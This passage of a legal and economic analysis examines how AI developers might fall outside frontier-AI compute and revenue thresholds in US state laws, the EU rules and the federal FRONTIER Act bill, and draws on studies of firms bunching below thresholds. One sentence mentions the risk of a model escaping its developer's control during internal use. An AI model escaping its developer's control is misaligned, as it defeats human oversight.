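The same applies to contractors. If A hires B to carry out the second stage on A's instructions, A has probably used all the computing power. Similarly, under EU law, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then releases it is the provider.

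If a joint venture is a separate company and does all the training, there is no gap to exploit, because one person has used all the compute. If the companies instead cooperate under a contract without forming a new company, the venture still counts as a person in New York and Illinois. In California, that depends on how a court interprets "person". In the EU, when a consortium has several organisations develop a model and then releases it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium.

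In an arm's-length sale, A trained the model for its own purposes and had no part in B's plans, so it is hard to call them a group acting in concert. The EU rules cover this case more easily because B's 5 × 10^25 operations are about 71% of A's 7 × 10^25, well above the one-third share at which a modifier normally becomes a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the modifier and the original provider may both have to comply, and Orrick adds that the modifier's duties relate only to its modifications. Each company's share is also several times the EU threshold of 10^25, so dividing the training of this model would not avoid EU coverage.

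Several companies might avoid systemic-risk duties by dividing a model's training among themselves. Suppose company A trains a model with 7 × 10^24 operations, B adds 2.3 × 10^24 and a third company adds 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.23 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, but each addition is just under a third of the compute already used to train the model that the company received. If the Commission measured each addition against that earlier compute, none of the companies would normally have systemic-risk duties. However, this works only if the companies act independently, and the Commission can depart from the one-third figure because it is a guide.

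If A publishes its model for anyone to download, A is the provider in the EU, not the website that hosts the file. B's main difficulty under the state laws is knowing whether they cover it. On the broad reading, B's 5 × 10^25 operations make it a frontier developer if training the original model took more than 5 × 10^25, but A may never have revealed that figure, and outside estimates are rough. The state laws have no equivalent of the substitute figure that the Commission lets modifiers use when they don't know the original model's compute.

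Companies can also combine models without joint training. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a system of six open models, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, that take one another's answers as input. The system beat GPT-4o on a test of instruction following. The operator of such a system has not trained a model, so it would have no duties under the state laws, however capable the system was.

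### Selling a finished model

A company that sells a complete frontier model remains a frontier developer, because one past training run is enough to keep it covered. Illinois uses "trains" instead of "has trained", so the seller's status there is slightly less certain. The buyer has trained nothing, so it is not a frontier developer and can offer the model to millions of people without publishing a transparency report.

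The public would probably still get one report. Under the state definitions, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, copying or modification, unless the main purpose of the transfer is to develop or evaluate the model. Selling the model to C for commercial use counts as deployment, so A has to publish a report by the time of the sale. It is less clear whether a sister company counts as a third party. If it doesn't, a group could train a model in one subsidiary, release it through another, and argue that the subsidiary with the duties never deployed anything.

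The duty to report incidents is harder to apply once the model has been sold. New York requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but A could argue that the model stopped being its own when C bought it. C is the company most likely to notice an incident, but it has no duty to report one. Under the broad reading, even slight fine-tuning would make C a frontier developer too, but under the narrow reading C would have to use more than 10^26 operations of its own.

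Coverage depends on whether C buys company A or only its model. If C buys the company, A is still a frontier developer and C's revenue now counts towards A's. If C buys only the model's parameters and A later dissolves, no frontier developer remains.

New York and Illinois partly anticipated transfers. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, so the state learns of the sale. There is also a weak argument that C could face the daily $1,000 penalty, which applies to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. However, the statutes never define a large frontier model, and they penalise only the lack of a disclosure required by the section, which only large frontier developers have to make.

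The EU guidelines leave fewer gaps. If A supplies the model to C in the EU, A has placed it on the market and is the provider. If A supplies it elsewhere and C builds it into a product that it sells in the EU, A is still the provider, unless A has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the EU, in which case C is the provider. The guidelines don't state this rule for a buyer that releases the model on its own, though the same logic would make C the provider.

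### Detecting compute structuring

In the examples so far, the companies have been open about what each of them did. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) covers concealment. Seferis and Fist define compute structuring as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation, and compare it to breaking a large bank transfer into small ones so that the bank doesn't report it.

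Under the state laws, a single company does not become exempt by splitting its training among several cloud providers. The total number of operations is the same, and a company that tells the state otherwise is evading the law. Splitting the training does matter for enforcement, especially where officials rely on cloud companies to notice large training runs. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so. The three enacted state laws have no such requirement.

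Seferis and Fist's approach depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
2. Those providers can record the main technical features of each job without looking at the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They can share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

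The second and third largely describe what providers already do. The fourth is only partly in place, and Seferis and Fist consider the obstacle political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. The first is plausible for rented computing, but a laboratory that owns its data centres isn't a customer of any provider, so it wouldn't appear in these records unless it reported on itself.

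The method sorts the recorded jobs into training, possible training and other work. It then adds up a customer's possible training jobs, whether they ran one after another or at the same time, and flags the customer for inspection if the total or the speed is too high. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms, arguing that few companies can afford frontier training and that an unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with missing a training run.

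The method is meant to slow evaders down. Seferis and Fist count it as a success if avoiding detection stretches a training run to three years or more, by which time frontier models will have advanced. They cite estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. Over three years that is a factor of 27, so matching a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would then take about 4.4 × 10^24. By the time the evader finished, other developers could train an equally capable model without reaching the state threshold. The delay would give regulators time to prepare for that capability, but they would still have to deal with it.

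Seferis and Fist argue from their assumptions and don't test the method on real frontier runs. They acknowledge that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent that kind of work. They also say the method would fail if future techniques let separate sites train parts of a frontier model with almost no communication. They suggest monitoring the research closely and, if necessary, verifying the work through the chips themselves.

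The method would also have trouble with A and B because it adds up each customer's jobs separately, and A and B are two customers with their own names and bank accounts. A regulator would need to combine customers that share an owner or have passed a model between them. Even then, the records would prove only that the two runs produced one model. In New York, that could help show that the companies acted in concert, but in California, on the narrow reading, they would have broken no law.

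### The dispute over decentralised training

Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, partly because no single site has enough electricity. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that this could undermine thresholds by making the full size of a run harder for the state to see. Its main concern is that this could weaken rules requiring data centres to check the identity of large customers, since a run spread across enough sites might not look large at any of them.

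The essay acknowledges that sites have to exchange updates constantly and that the speed of light limits how fast they can do it. When it was written, nobody knew whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. The essay also expresses little concern about the leading laboratories. Still, it predicts steady progress, because large companies, universities, open-source groups and Chinese developers would all benefit from the technique for reasons unrelated to regulation.

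Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the same year, calls the worry misplaced. A company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it, despite a good chance of eventually being found out, and the article considers this vanishingly unlikely.

The reply is convincing about established companies that want to sell what they train. A frontier run involves many employees, a large bill for chips and, at the end, a product good enough to raise questions about how it was trained. The reply is less convincing about how much such a company risks. The fines are small next to the cost of training, so most of the deterrent has to come from losing customers, investors and staff. The cost argument also weakens as computing gets cheaper. At the rate of improvement used earlier, the $140 million run would cost about $42 million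 after three years.

The technical evidence is too old to settle how far decentralised training can go. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of up to a billion parameters, about a thousand times below frontier scale. The experiments cut communication by a factor of around 500, but Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would still be easy to notice in a frontier run.

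How much this threatens a law depends on what the law counts. Harned points out that one provision of President Biden's 2023 order covered only models trained in a single data centre, so spreading the work among sites could have taken a model outside it. The current state definitions count a model's operations wherever they take place, so decentralising the work leaves the total unchanged and affects only how easily an outsider could check it.

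## Revenue tests, affiliates and control

The state laws combine affiliates' revenue but not their compute, so dividing a training run between sister companies may keep each of them below the compute threshold. The bill that the New York State Senate passed applies the $500 million revenue test to what a developer and its affiliates "collectively" earned in the preceding calendar year. No court or regulator has interpreted the test, so if the wording doesn't settle a case, any answer is an inference from the text and related laws.

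### What counts as revenue

Suppose a supermarket group with $30 billion in yearly sales sets up a subsidiary laboratory, which trains a frontier model and earns $2 million from a trial product. Because the group controls the laboratory, the laboratory's revenue under the test is just over $30 billion, and it has all the duties of a large frontier developer. A laboratory with this parent can afford to comply, although grocery sales are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Foreign sales count too, because the definition has no geographical limit.

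California and New York don't define gross revenue. Money raised from investors isn't revenue, but interest on it is harder to classify, because most companies report interest separately from revenue while tax rules often include it in gross receipts. A laboratory that holds $12.5 billion at 4% interest receives $500 million a year. Charities report donations as revenue, so a nonprofit laboratory that receives $600 million in gifts could be a large frontier developer, whereas raising $600 million by selling shares would not make a company one.

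Sales within a group can push its total revenue over the threshold. Suppose a laboratory earns $280 million from customers and pays $250 million to rent chips from a sister company that has no other customers. The two companies' revenues add up to $530 million, but consolidated accounts, which leave out internal sales, would show $280 million. The word "collectively" slightly favours the consolidated figure, since it treats the companies as a single unit.

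A developer with revenue close to the $500 million threshold can lawfully move some of it to a later year or to another company. To move it to a later year, the developer can start a large contract in January instead of December. Sending the invoice late isn't enough, because under accounting rules companies generally recognise revenue when they provide the service. To move it to another company, the developer can sell through an unaffiliated distributor. If customers would pay $600 million for its model, and a cloud company buys access at 80% of that price and resells it, the developer's revenue is $480 million. The $120 million it gives up is probably far more than compliance would cost, so using a distributor only makes sense for a developer that wanted one anyway.

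### What control means

New York's definition of an affiliate covers anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The amendment does not define "control", so a court would probably look at how other laws use the word.

The definition closely resembles the one in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405, which defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. New York's Department of Financial Services, which administers the RAISE Act, uses almost the same test in its cybersecurity regulation, as does California's Corporations Code for most purposes. A test based on actual power is therefore the most likely reading in both states.

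Other laws use fixed percentages, which give different answers for the same owners.

| Rule | Test of control | Investor with 30% of the votes | Each owner of a 50-50 company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 405 | Power to direct management and policies | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts |
| California Corporations Code, for certain transactions | More than 50% of the votes | No | No |
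| Federal merger-notification rules | At least 50% of the votes, or the right to name half the directors | No | Yes |
| New York Insurance Law | Power to direct, presumed at 10% of the votes | Presumed | Presumed |

The Department of Financial Services administers both the RAISE Act and the Insurance Law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended RAISE Act gives the department broad rulemaking authority, so the department could presumably write its own definition of control. If it copied the Insurance Law's 10% presumption, a start-up with one wealthy investor might have to prove that the investor does not control it.

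### Investors, joint ventures, foundations and founders

Suppose a start-up has $60 million in revenue, and a cloud company with $200 billion in revenue holds 30% of its shares and appoints one of its seven directors. Under the power test, the cloud company probably doesn't control the start-up. It might also be able to veto a sale of the business or an issue of new shares, but investors commonly have such rights to protect their money, and these rights don't let them direct the business. The answer could change if the start-up depended on the cloud company for all its chips under a contract that let the cloud company decide which models to train.

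Google's stake in Anthropic was a fairly clear case of investment without control. In early 2025, Google held about 14% of the company but had no voting rights or board seats. Even the 10% presumption would not apply to such shares, because it is based on voting power.

Affiliates also include companies under common control. If an investment fund controls both a start-up and an airline, the airline's revenue counts towards the start-up's total. A start-up that sells a 60% stake to such a fund could therefore cross the revenue threshold without increasing its own sales.

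The power test works badly for a joint venture with two equal owners. Each can block the other, but neither can direct the company alone. If neither controls it, a venture with $50 million in revenue would remain below the threshold even if its owners each had $10 billion. In New York and Illinois, two owners who run the venture under a shareholders' agreement could be a group acting in concert, and so be treated as one person that controls it, in which case their revenue would count. The argument is weaker in California, whose law doesn't define "person". In any of these states, a casting vote or the right to choose the chief executive could be enough to give one owner control.

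A nonprofit parent is an affiliate like any other. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company but had the power to appoint its directors, which counts as control under the power test. This makes no practical difference to OpenAI, whose own revenue is far above the threshold. It could matter for a smaller laboratory whose parent foundation also controlled a profitable business. For example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, so a laboratory that the foundation controlled would have to include the drug company's sales in its revenue.

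Two companies can be affiliates because the same founder controls both, even if they do no business with each other. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X before they merged in March 2025. Under the state definition, X's revenue would have counted towards xAI's total even before the merger.

It is harder to say whether Musk controlled the car maker Tesla. If he did, its revenue would have counted for xAI as well. In 2024, a Delaware judge found that Musk, with about 22% of the votes, controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay package. Delaware then amended its corporate law in 2025 so that a minority shareholder needs at least a third of the votes to count as controlling. Those rules concern duties to shareholders and don't govern AI laws, but a developer with a powerful minority founder should expect a similar argument about control.

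### Spin-outs and mergers

The revenue test uses the previous year's figures but does not specify when to identify the affiliates. Suppose that in November 2027 a group with $3 billion in revenue makes its laboratory, which earned $20 million that year, an independent company. If "its affiliates" means the laboratory's affiliates when a duty would apply, it has none in 2028, so its total is $20 million and it is not large. If the phrase means its affiliates in 2027, its total is about $3 billion and it remains large until the end of 2028.

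The two readings also differ for mergers. If a company that earned $10 billion in 2027 buys a laboratory in May 2028, the laboratory becomes large that month on the first reading and in January 2029 on the second.

The first reading fits the wording better, since a company's affiliates are most naturally the ones it has now. It also makes sense in most spin-outs, because a laboratory that has lost a rich parent may be less able to pay for compliance. But the parent could give the departing laboratory $5 billion in cash, which is not revenue. Even after a spin-out, the laboratory would still have an affiliate if its former parent kept a right to appoint most of its directors, or if one shareholder controlled both companies.

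### The delay before a growing laboratory becomes large

Suppose a laboratory with no affiliates earns $40 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027. It trains a frontier model in early 2027 and releases it in April. Throughout 2027, the relevant figure is its 2026 revenue of $40 million, so the laboratory has only the lighter duties.

If the laboratory takes in a steady $75 million a month, its revenue passes $500 million in late July. But it does not become large until January 1, 2028, about nine months after its model came into use.

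New York and California have no general grace period at that point, so the laboratory needs a framework that day. New York also bars it from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. As worded, the duty to include risk summaries in a transparency report arises when a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so the laboratory would not have to add them to its report for the April model unless it substantially modified that model.

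The delay lets a developer know its status for the whole of 2028 once its 2027 accounts are complete, unless its affiliates change. It also delays a developer's exit. A large developer whose revenue fell to $450 million in 2028 would keep that status until January 2029.

The case for a delay is weaker when revenue grows more than twentyfold in a year, as it does here, because the test relies on a figure that no longer describes the developer.

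### How the states arrived at $500 million

SB 53 originally had no revenue test, and the version amended on July 8, 2025 defined a "large developer" by compute alone. A July 16 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an agreed amendment that limited the definition to developers with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue, to avoid undue burdens on smaller start-ups. The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

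The analysis presents the revenue test as a response to a working group on AI that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. The group had called training compute an imperfect way to decide which models to cover, and suggested using it as an initial filter for closer scrutiny. A revenue test is an odd response, since revenue is an even poorer guide to what a model can do, but it does address the separate concern about the cost to start-ups.

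Anthropic had also suggested a cut-off of around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California adopted only the revenue figure. If it had included spending as an alternative to revenue, the law could have covered well-funded laboratories before they had customers.

By September, the legislature had raised the figure to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to address opposition, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The same amendments created the lower tier of frontier developers, so they affected companies in different ways:

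| Revenue of a developer above the compute threshold | July committee version | September version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $80 million | No duties as a developer | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $600 million | Full duties | Full duties |

The September changes therefore weakened the bill for mid-sized developers but extended it to the smallest.

New York's 2025 Act used a $100 million compute-spending test. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Governor Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The 2026 amendment replaced the test with California's revenue test.

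The older spending test would have covered the laboratory in the earlier example by early 2027, because its first frontier run would have cost about $140 million at the rental price used for other examples. That test also needed no rules about affiliates' unrelated businesses. But it would not have covered a rich company that trained its model for $60 million.

### Laboratories that spend heavily and sell little

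By late 2025, several laboratories had raised billions of dollars with hardly any customers. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that July, before releasing anything. Reflection AI, which develops open models, raised $2 billion in October. These figures are more than a year old, and any of these companies may have found customers since.

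At the same rental price, $2 billion would pay for about 14 runs of 10^26 operations. Any of these laboratories that completed such a run with revenue below $500 million would have only the lighter duties, unless an investor with enough revenue controlled it.

Supporters of the revenue test could point out that a laboratory without customers exposes fewer people to its models. This lowers the risk of misuse by customers, but does much less to lower the risk that a model is stolen or escapes its developer's control during internal use.

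### The FRONTIER Act's test of revenue and spending

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines the two approaches. The federal bill has two tiers above the basic duties, and a frontier developer must meet both tests to enter either tier. The amounts include those of affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
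| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A developer can't reduce the figure by recording these costs as long-term assets instead of immediate expenses. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in the press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to substantial research and development investments would spare smaller innovators.

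The bill rechecks the totals on the first day of every month. Suppose the laboratory with $40 million in revenue in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 spends $600 million on AI in the first year and $1.2 billion in the second. Its spending is even across each year, and it spent nothing on AI before 2026. On February 1, 2027, its revenue total is $115 million, so it meets the revenue threshold. Its spending total reaches exactly $1 billion on May 1, which makes it large under the bill. The framework, audit and registration duties start 90 days later, on July 30, about five months before it would count as large under the state laws.

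That comparison assumes the bill has been law for at least a year, because these duties can't start sooner than a year after enactment. They could not bind any laboratory before December 2027.

A company also gains less from timing its sales under the 36-month total. Moving a sale from December to January can postpone large status by a year under the state laws, but usually by only a month under the bill. A single bad year is less likely to end that status, because the total still includes the other two years.

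The combined test doesn't cover every well-funded laboratory, though. The results below assume that each developer has trained a frontier model and has no affiliates.

| Developer | Large under the state laws? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research laboratory with no sales, spends $3 billion on AI over three years | No | No, unless interest counts as revenue |
| Start-up earning $30 million a year, spends $1.5 billion over three years | No | Yes |
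| Software company earning $2 billion a year, spends $700 million on AI over three years | Yes | No |

The bill would improve on the state laws for the start-up but not for the research laboratory, which falls below the revenue threshold however much it spends. The laboratory's coverage could depend on whether interest counts as gross revenue, which the bill doesn't define either. Cash of $2 billion at 4% earns $80 million a year, or more than $50 million in eight months.

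### Affiliates in the FRONTIER Act

The bill's definition of an affiliate appears to omit direct control by mistake. It covers an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another, is controlled by another, or shares a controller with another. The state definition covers both direct and indirect control.

Suppose the supermarket group directly owns all the shares in its laboratory, as parent companies usually do. On a literal reading, the group is not an affiliate because there is no intermediary between them. If the laboratory has earned $6 million over 36 months, it falls below the $50 million threshold and is not large, even though its parent earns $30 billion a year. If the group placed a holding company between itself and the laboratory, the group would become an affiliate and its revenue would count.

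The spending test has the same problem. If the direct parent buys the chips and employs the researchers, the laboratory may have spent little itself. Two companies that the same founder controls directly would also seem to escape, because no intermediary stands between the founder and either company.

A court might avoid this result, because "affiliate" ordinarily includes a direct parent and Congress has no obvious reason to count a grandparent's revenue but not a parent's. The drafters probably shortened the common phrase "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries" and dropped "directly" by mistake. But judges are often reluctant to add words to a statute's definition, and a developer could reasonably rely on the text. Congress could fix this by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary". No court or regulator has considered the definition.

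The current Congress has little time left for such an amendment. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on July 23, 2026. The bill has six sponsors, three from each party. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

If a later version of the bill passed, its tests could replace the state tests for many purposes. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes a ban on new state requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

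### Which developers face penalties

A developer's revenue affects both its duties under these laws and the likely consequences of breaking them. California's penalty section, like New York's, applies only to large frontier developers. The New York amendment also reduced the maximum penalties. An article on Mondaq gives the maximums in the 2025 text as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present figures.

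| Law | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | No penalty under the main penalty section | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Up to $1 million per violation per day for transparency and reporting failures; up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order | $10,000 a day for registration failures |

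A frontier developer with $80 million in revenue that published its transparency report 30 days late would face no penalty under New York's penalty section, but a penalty of up to $30 million under the federal bill. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. Wilful violations of the bill's emergency-order provisions would be criminal.

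State officials may still be able to act against smaller developers. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general sue over unlawful business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In New York, Executive Law section 63(12) lets the attorney general seek a court order against repeated or persistent illegality in business. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, which supports the argument for using that power. A small developer could answer that the legislature deliberately confined the Act's penalties to large developers. No court has decided whether the unfair competition law or section 63(12) can be used against smaller developers in this way.

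New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act against large developers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit on November 17. A separate office in the Department of Financial Services had opened registration a week earlier, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state's announcement did not name any company the law covers.

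### What New York's ownership disclosures reveal

When a large frontier developer registers, it must give New York some of the information needed to apply the control test. A privately held developer lists everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did at any time in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of at least 50%.

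An investor with 30% would therefore appear in a private laboratory's statement but could be left out once the laboratory lists its shares, though federal securities filings would normally still disclose the stake. A private subsidiary of a public company seems to meet both conditions, so it is unclear which rule applies. Under either rule, the statement would name a parent that owned most of the shares.

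Ownership percentages don't establish who controls a company. The Act doesn't require the developer to list voting agreements, rights to appoint directors or its investors' other companies. A statement showing that one person owns 40% of a laboratory would not reveal that the same person also controls a bank, though the office could ask for more information.

The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. The Act is unclear on whether the list will include their owners. The Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from the public records law but doesn't mention disclosure statements. Outsiders may therefore be able to request the ownership information, subject to that law's general exemptions.

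Large developers share the office's costs, so they also have a financial reason to notice which companies are missing from the list. The Act calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify how to calculate them. If five companies split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million, and adding a sixth would reduce that to about $1.67 million.

The disclosure requirement is least useful for checking whether a developer is below the threshold. If a company overlooks an affiliate and wrongly concludes that its total revenue is $450 million, it won't file a statement, so New York won't receive the ownership information that might have exposed the mistake.

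## How organisations behave near legal thresholds

Developers might not avoid coverage even where the wording of the laws lets them. The laws are too new to show how developers will behave, but economists have studied many older thresholds in employment, securities and banking law. They found that companies often stay just below a threshold to avoid fairly modest costs, and that some report being below it when they are not.

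### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold. Economists measure it by comparing the number of firms near the threshold with the number they would expect without the rule. Suppose a law applies to firms with 50 or more employees. A smooth curve fitted to the number of firms at sizes well away from 50 predicts 110 firms with 49 employees and 106 with 50. If the real numbers are 200 and 60, there are 90 more firms than expected at 49 and 46 fewer at 50. The shortfall at 50 can account for 46 of the extra firms at 49. The other 44 would probably have been a little larger than 50 without the law.

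Researchers cannot observe the expected number, so they have to estimate it. They can fit a curve or use figures from years when the rule was not in force. They can also repeat the calculation at sizes where no rule takes effect, to check whether firms just cluster at round numbers.

Researchers can also use bunching to estimate what a rule costs firms. A firm that would naturally have 51 employees loses little by staying at 49 to avoid the rule, while one that would have 90 loses so much that it prefers to comply. A marginal firm somewhere between these sizes would find staying at 49 as costly as complying. If researchers can estimate what that firm would lose by staying at 49, they can estimate the cost of complying without relying on what companies tell regulators.

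The count alone doesn't show how the 200 firms came to report 49 employees. Some may have stopped hiring, which is avoidance, while others may have 52 employees but report 49, which is evasion.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many duties at 50 employees, including a works council (a body that represents staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, mainly for about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees and didn't return to a normal pattern until about 59. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47.

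They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, less a fixed saving worth 94% of one worker's yearly pay. (The saving may come from the better records that firms have to keep.) For a firm that hires its 50th employee, the total is

50 × 0.023 − 0.941 ≈ 0.21

or about a fifth of one worker's pay. They also estimated that the rules reduced French output by about 3.4%, assuming that wages couldn't fully adjust.

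Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, challenged this account. They calculated each firm's size from payroll records, which employers must file for every employee, with heavy fines for errors. The spike at 49 disappeared. Comparing these figures with the sizes firms had declared showed that the share of firms under-reporting rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped at firms that really had 50, and by two at firms that had 51, so both groups declared 49 more often than honest mistakes would explain.

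Firms could under-report their size with little risk because the declared figure didn't affect their taxes, so tax inspectors paid little attention to it. But unions and employees often relied on it because it was the only public figure. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the real size did. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others.

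Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, citing the penalties and the 2,190 inspectors France employed in 2009. They also found real changes near the threshold, such as longer working hours and more investment per worker. Payroll data gave them a similar cost estimate, because the estimate depends mainly on the shortage of firms well above 50 employees. This defence of the estimate is reasonable, but it assumes that firms above the threshold follow the rules, and many had no works council. Misreporting seems to be the better-supported explanation for why so many firms declare 49 employees.

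Some groups may also have split themselves into smaller companies. Garicano and colleagues found that the break at 50 employees was weaker when they added up the employees of each group's subsidiaries, as one would expect if some groups had divided their workforce. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the break also appeared among stand-alone firms. The American state laws allow a similar split of compute, since they add up affiliates' revenue but not their computing operations.

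### US companies and the value of their shares

Several US securities rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by investors who aren't its affiliates. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, collected this figure from annual reports for 1994 to 2018 and found companies bunching below three thresholds. They found no bunching at a threshold in years when it was not in force, or at comparison values that triggered no rule.

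| Float threshold | What changes above it | Marginal company's float without the rule | Estimated net cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | Outside audit of internal controls, earlier filing deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Newly listed companies lose several exemptions | $838 million | $710,000 |

Share prices fluctuate, so a company can't keep its float at exactly $74.9 million, and the excess spreads over a range of values. Ewens and colleagues therefore compared cumulative curves, which show the share of companies at or below each value, for years with and without the rule. When companies shrink to stay below a threshold, the curve rises early and leaves a bulge of area A between the two. If f is the density of companies at the threshold without the rule, and D is how far the marginal company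 shrinks, the bulge is roughly a triangle with base D and height f × D. So

A ≈ f × D² ÷ 2, and D ≈ √(2A ÷ f)

At the $75 million threshold, D is about $20 million. The study converts this to a cost using an existing estimate of what companies lose by carrying too much debt, because companies made the change by borrowing. Those just below a threshold reduced their float but left the business much as it was. They paid out more to shareholders and borrowed to replace the money, with no detectable change in their investment or the share held by insiders. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of the financial year, when float is measured, but not in the third.

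Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, puts the long-run cost at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. In an official survey, companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year for the internal-control rules, about four times the estimate in the table. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because many of the surveyed companies were larger and the bunching estimate subtracts any benefit from complying. Still, lawmakers have reason to treat an industry's own estimates cautiously.

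### US banks and moving thresholds

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and more on those with over $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) analysed about 40,000 quarterly observations of US banks from 2001 to 2019. Banks bunched below both thresholds after the Act, but not before it. They didn't bunch at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers is an unlikely explanation.

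The estimated cost was 0.41% of profits at the first threshold and another 0.11% at the second, or about $4.2 million a year in total for a $50 billion bank. The calculation uses the size the marginal bank would have chosen without the rule, S, and the threshold, T. If d is the natural logarithm of S ÷ T, then

cost as a share of profits ≈ 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d) ≈ d² ÷ 2

If the rule costs a bank 0.41% of its profits, d ≈ 0.094, so the marginal bank would have had about $11 billion in assets and gave up 9% of its size to avoid the rule. A bank near its most profitable size earns very little on its last few assets, so it loses little profit by shrinking slightly. Halving the cut in size reduces the lost profit to about a quarter.

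In 2019 regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed paper *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports that bunching at $50 billion declined afterwards and that banks grew past that size about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion, where fewer new duties begin. Some banks still grew past both thresholds. There was too little data to analyse bunching at $700 billion, because only six banks had assets between $600 billion and $800 billion.

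An earlier reform had a similar effect on smaller banks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes significant bunching of banks below $250 million in assets from 1996 to 2004, when that threshold determined duties under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law about lending in banks' local communities. There was no such bunching between 1986 and 1993, before the reform.

A business can also stay below a threshold by using several partners. Dodd–Frank caps debit-card fees only for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank critical of such thresholds, financial technology companies keep the higher fees by working with partner banks below that size. Their combined card business can grow as long as no partner bank crosses the threshold. On a narrow reading of California's law, companies that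 train one model in stages could benefit in the same way.

### Chips designed around an export limit

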